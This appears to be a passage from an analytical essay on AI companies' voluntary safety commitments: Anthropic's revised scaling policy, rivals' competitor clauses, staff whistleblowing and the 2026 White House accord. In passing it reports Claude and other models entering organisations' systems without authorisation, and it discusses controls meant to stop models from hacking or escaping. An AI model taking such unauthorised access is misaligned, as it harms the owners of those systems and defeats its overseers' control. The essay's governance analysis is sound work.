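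Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive after reading it closely. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last. They still worry mainly that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Chris Painter of METR also welcomed the reports, but he worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise slowly without any single moment triggering an alarm.

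### Breach, amendment or no obligation?

Version 3.0 was an amendment under the policy's own rules. Anthropic had said from the start that the policy would change, the board approved the new version, and the company published it with reasons. No critic has shown that Anthropic trained or released a model that the version in force at the time prohibited.

People who call the change a breach must therefore mean that Anthropic broke a second promise, which was not to weaken the first when keeping it became a burden. The written policy contained no such promise, but some employees talked as if it did, and the company benefited when people believed them.

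Anthropic's policy resembles the Ministerial Code, which the prime minister can rewrite and which therefore restrains ministers more than it restrains the prime minister. The policy restrains an engineer or a product manager, while the leaders who can amend it have to follow only the procedure for amendments. The convention on royal assent is different, because a king could not free himself from it by announcing a new policy and giving good reasons. The peers who breached convention in 1909 also had reasons, but Asquith did not accept that those reasons turned the breach into an amendment.

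The evidence that Anthropic felt an obligation is mixed. The company built costly safeguards, reported small lapses that outsiders might never have found, and spent about a year rewriting the policy. Thomas treated the criticism as largely fair, which is one of Hart's signs that someone accepts a rule. But Karnofsky objects to the view that weakening such a policy is "inherently dishonorable". He wants people to judge each change on its merits, with some friction but no strong presumption against it.

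Anthropic's leaders seem to have felt bound to follow the current text and to change it openly, but not to undertake a long pause alone once they had come to think such a pause harmful. That obligation is real but much narrower than many people had believed. Their behavior also fits the repeated-game model, in which a promise holds while keeping it requires little sacrifice and fails when it requires more. A company that had honestly changed its mind would have behaved the same way, so the revision alone cannot show whether Anthropic did so or abandoned a promise that had become too hard to keep.

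A costly delay under the new policy would be better evidence. The blogger thezvi, who expects Anthropic to keep finding reasons to go ahead, has promised to admit being wrong if the company ever pauses for a long time at significant cost.

California's law probably would not have prevented the change. It allows companies to weaken their frameworks if they publish a justification, and Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore have no outside enforcer, even while it remains in force.

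### How other companies allow for their rivals

Other developers also let their precautions depend on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

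OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction from Appendix A. OpenAI starts with its full precautions and may relax them if even one rival is careless. Anthropic promises to add precautions only when every relevant rival is careful, or when none is close. OpenAI's trigger is easier for outsiders to see, because a release is public, whereas Anthropic may have to judge models that its rivals are still developing in secret. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as high-risk and which safeguards are comparable.

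In a repeated game, OpenAI's threat to relax its precautions could deter rivals from relaxing theirs, since a careless company would lose some of its advantage if OpenAI retaliated. The threat would not deter a company that did not care whether OpenAI was careful, and carrying it out would also harm the public. If OpenAI applies its conditions strictly, they limit how far it could lower its precautions to match a rival's.

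Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in February 2025, saying that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The blogger andreisavine goes too far in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* by concluding that every other major developer had already used Anthropic's argument by 2026. For example, the post says that Meta had no framework, but Meta had published one in early 2025.

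Some of the 2026 changes added commitments or detail. OpenAI's new framework in May committed it to rating every new model in four categories of risk, and the Future of Life Institute also credited Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller documents that summer. But a company can publish a fuller document without promising to stop development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

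### Staff as enforcers

Employees often know about a broken promise long before outsiders do. Anthropic's policy lets its employees report possible violations anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates. The company promises to protect people who report violations and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

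Ordinary office pressure may matter more than formal complaints. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky often heard colleagues say that if they changed a precaution, they would have to explain why in the next update. He expects much of the pressure to meet the new Roadmap to come from embarrassment, annoyed bosses and performance reviews.

These pressures help enforce the policy as written, but they do less to stop the company's leaders from rewriting it, because an employee cannot report a properly approved amendment as a violation. Anthropic's staff had a chance to object to version 3.0. According to Thomas, many of them had access to early discussions by January 2025, and even more could read near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. But employees who own shares in a company would also lose money in a long pause, so they may not be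 the most reliable defenders of a promise to pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to read the full Risk Reports. Since July 2026, the company has had to show the complete text to only 200 employees, and it may give the rest a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic says that it has grown and that some of the information is highly sensitive. The new rule still leaves many employees who could speak up if the company broke its commitments.

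Employees can enforce a promise only if they can safely speak up, and OpenAI raised doubts about that when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It announced the dismissals on 9 October 2026. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

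The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are at least partly compatible. A researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something he should not have, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened without knowing what the researchers sent. OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, but its remaining staff may become more cautious with METR whichever account is right, and outside evaluators depend on frank conversations with employees. California's whistleblower protection may not help much, since it covers reports to public authorities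 and to certain people within the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

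## The White House accord of September 2026 as a possible convention

On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed a single accord. Any signatory could withdraw from it, but none can rewrite it alone, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its own safety policy with its board's approval. Of all the developers' promises, the accord comes closest to a declared convention, a rule said to begin with a statement by those it binds.

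### Where the accord came from

The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that he began thinking about it at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

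Zuckerberg had an interest in the outcome. Earlier that month, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) said that Zuckerberg had reportedly phoned Trump about a proposed AI regulator, and that every binding review Washington had proposed had ended up voluntary. Perry and Tucker's warning about declared conventions applies here, since whoever drafts one can write it to suit themselves. But the draft also placed a burden on Meta. Reviewers had criticised Meta's own framework for giving its board no power over releases, and the accord at least makes a board committee responsible for overseeing safety controls.

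### What the six companies promised

The accord runs to fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Its official name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), and the document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

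Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
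3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them.

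The accord has no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution, in a way". It isn't a constitutional convention in the strict sense, because six of its seven signatories represented companies. The useful comparison is with how conventions begin and what keeps them going.

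The accord also contains no promise to slow down, though Amodei had spent September calling for a slower pace. On the day of the signing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Under the accord, however, a company could install all four layers and still develop models as fast as it liked, provided it dealt with any problems the auditors found. This makes the accord easier to keep than the old promise to pause, because a company gains little by breaking it. For the same reason, years of compliance would be little evidence of whether the same companies would hold back a valuable model.

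### Who did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch. The companies' reasons are unclear. Both had made promises to the White House in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024, so they probably don't object to voluntary promises in general.

No foreign developer signed the accord. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes the signatories as six major American companies. American executives drafted the text for a meeting with their own president, so DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France probably never had the chance to join. Trump also presented AI as a contest with China that would have no "second place". The American and Chinese governments had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he told reporters he hadn't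 wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading".

The distillers' advertising ban collapsed partly because beer and wine producers had never joined it. Companies outside the White House accord are a smaller threat to it, because an auditor and a board committee cost a large company very little compared with giving up television advertising. Outside companies would matter much more if the six signatories ever added a promise to delay.

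### The dates agreed in December

In September the agreement had no timetable. Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee it, and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The government then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability".

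On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced the dates below, as listed by Stan. The last two columns separate what outsiders could check from what they mostly could not.

| Deadline | Commitment | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team and someone to lead it | Whether colleagues have to listen to the team |
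| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether there is a named auditor | Whether the auditor is independent and sees enough |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap is public | Whether the planned controls would work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the company says it has them | Whether the standards demand much |
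| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check whether the company is complying | Whether the company reports a meeting | What the committee learned, or how hard the company tried to hold it |

In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to stop models from accessing systems in "unexpected" ways, whereas the September text uses the word "unintended". If a company tests a model that it expects to try to escape, an escape would be unintended but hardly unexpected. The difference is probably due to loose drafting, but anyone who later wanted to narrow the promise could use it.

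The executives also signed the September text, while the dates come from the White House's account of what the companies agreed. As of 6 December the commitments were still voluntary.

### Applying the checklist

Legal writing on conventions suggests asking who the parties to a rule are, how clear it is, whether the parties accept it, what its reason and precedents are, and whether anyone criticises a breach.

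The companies making the promise are easy to identify. The signatories wrote that "each of our companies" was committed, so the promise should outlast the people who signed it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was giving a speech at a company event that day, but Brockman's signature presumably binds the company. Musk signed for xAI, and the White House now lists its parent, SpaceX, as the party, so SpaceX's board will apparently have to supply the committee. It is less certain who will receive the promise in the future. The four layers give the government no duties, and a later president may take no interest in an agreement Trump signed. The promises of 2023 lost their recipient in much the same way.

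The accord is clear in some places and vague in others. In the terms of the repeated game, the chance of detecting a breach is close to 1 if a company has hired no auditor, but may be close to 0 if it has hired one and its controls are poor. The wording on hacking can also be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a company breaches the accord whenever one of its models breaks into someone else's system, because the controls were supposed to prevent this. On a looser reading, which the companies will presumably prefer, it breaches the accord only if it had no serious controls. Under the strict reading, outsiders could often recognise a breach, sometimes before the company did, as Hugging Face apparently did in July.

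There is little evidence yet about acceptance. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done. Some executives may have signed mainly to avoid regulation, but they could still have accepted the accord, since in Hart's account people can accept a rule for practical reasons. The bigger difficulty is that, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Hiring an evaluator, for example, doesn't show a sense of obligation if the company would have hired one anyway.

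The accord's strongest claim to being a convention is the reason behind it. According to Mascellino, in the months before the signing Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. An outside check on controls is a sensible response. The companies also share a motive with the nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, because a disaster at one company could expose the rest to strict laws or public anger. Jennings thought a single precedent might be enough to establish a convention if there was a good reason for it.

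The accord will have no precedents of its own until the first deadline arrives. Perry and Tucker would instead accept an older practice of keeping such declarations, but AI developers have been making theirs only since 2023. In *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the Biden White House called the first set "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Three years later, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. The National Law Review reported that industry leaders thought the 2023 promises matched what the companies were already doing, so they are weak precedents too.

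AI developers have a better record on promises with a deadline and a visible result. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety frameworks by the Seoul deadline, though critics found some of them inadequate. A lenient lawyer might say that these companies have begun a practice of producing what they promised on time. That practice would support the duties to hire an auditor and announce a roadmap, but not yet the duty to have controls that work. Anyone who, like Jaconelli, requires practice of the declared rule itself would have to call the whole accord a policy for now.

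Last, somebody has to criticise a breach, and nobody clearly has that job. The board committee reviews its own company's compliance. The task force helped set the dates, but neither the accord nor the list of deadlines gives it the job of judging whether companies have met them. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which has the most experience of pursuing companies over broken promises.

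### Supporters and critics

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. The December dates strengthen the case for the accord. In just over nine weeks, four undated promises gained deadlines, and the companies had a first occasion to report to someone. British ministers' guidelines became binding in a similar way, after they were published and critics could cite a specific paragraph.

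Six companies also face the same deadlines, so any that falls behind will be conspicuous. A journalist can ask each company to name its auditor and print the answers in a table. Their executives will meet regularly, and none of them will want to be the only one without an answer. Huang said the developers were "moving together as one". If they meet the first deadlines, people will expect them to meet the next ones, and a company that refuses will have to explain why.

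The nuclear operators' institute relied on this kind of pressure among chief executives, but its president could read out every plant's grade. The AI companies have not agreed to show each other their auditors' findings, and none of the four layers requires them to publish them. So peer pressure may ensure that each company has an auditor, but not that it acts on the auditor's findings.

Critics doubt that the companies should police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and warned that incidents like the recent hacks would have worse consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

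They can also point out that the government may change its mind. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Speaker Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The prospect of a federal law therefore puts little added pressure on companies to keep the accord, although some state laws will require audits. The government could also become stricter without warning, as it did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Companies that cannot predict what officials will do have reason to pay more attention to those officials than to the accord's terms.

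The supporters are probably right that most of the companies will meet the December deadlines, because the deadlines are easy to meet and missing them would be embarrassing. The critics have the better argument about whether the controls will be any good, because that depends on someone having the information and authority to object.

### If a company misses a deadline

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 five of the companies have named their auditors and the sixth has not. It says it is still negotiating over how much of its system the auditor may inspect, and expects to sign a contract in March.

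The other five companies would strengthen the rule by promptly saying that the sixth had missed a date it agreed to, and by keeping their own auditors. It would help if the task force also said this and asked for a new date. If the sixth company then apologised, explained the delay and signed in February, its late contract would strengthen the accord more than six signed on time, because it would show that the companies regarded the date as a duty and that the sixth thought its lateness needed an excuse.

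They could go further and keep the sixth company out of their meetings on standards until it signed. Large customers could refuse to renew contracts until they had the auditor's name. These penalties would hurt the offender more than anyone else, and experiments and simulations suggest that groups sustain cooperation more easily when punishment works that way.

It would be much worse for the other five companies to dismiss their own auditors too, even though such retaliation sustains cooperation in the repeated game. The sixth company would lose almost nothing and might be relieved. The public would lose five audits, and the accord would end much as the distillers' ban on television advertising did once Seagram's rivals began advertising there too.

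A more likely danger is that the other five companies say nothing. They may expect to be late one day too, or may not want to quarrel with a company that buys their chips or rents them computing power. If nobody objects, each will reasonably conclude that 31 December meant "when convenient" and that 31 January means the same. The White House could do similar damage by announcing that all six had complied, on the grounds that negotiating with an auditor was close enough. Accepting a consultant whom the sixth company already pays could also do such damage. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves room to argue that such a consultant qualifies, and the other five might then look for something equally cheap.

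The companies could postpone the deadline without making the rule meaningless. If all six found before the end of December that too few firms could do the work, they could say so and publish a new date for everyone, and people would still know what counted as late. If a postponement were instead announced in January to accommodate the one company that had missed the deadline, the companies would learn that missing a deadline could get it changed.

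The board meeting due by 31 January would be a harder test, because the companies agreed only to "aim" to hold it. A company whose committee had not met could truthfully say that it had aimed to. The others could still insist that it explain what went wrong and when it will try again, and they would have to insist on this the first time a company missed the date. If a committee did meet and the auditor told it that the controls were failing, the other five companies might never find out about the failure.
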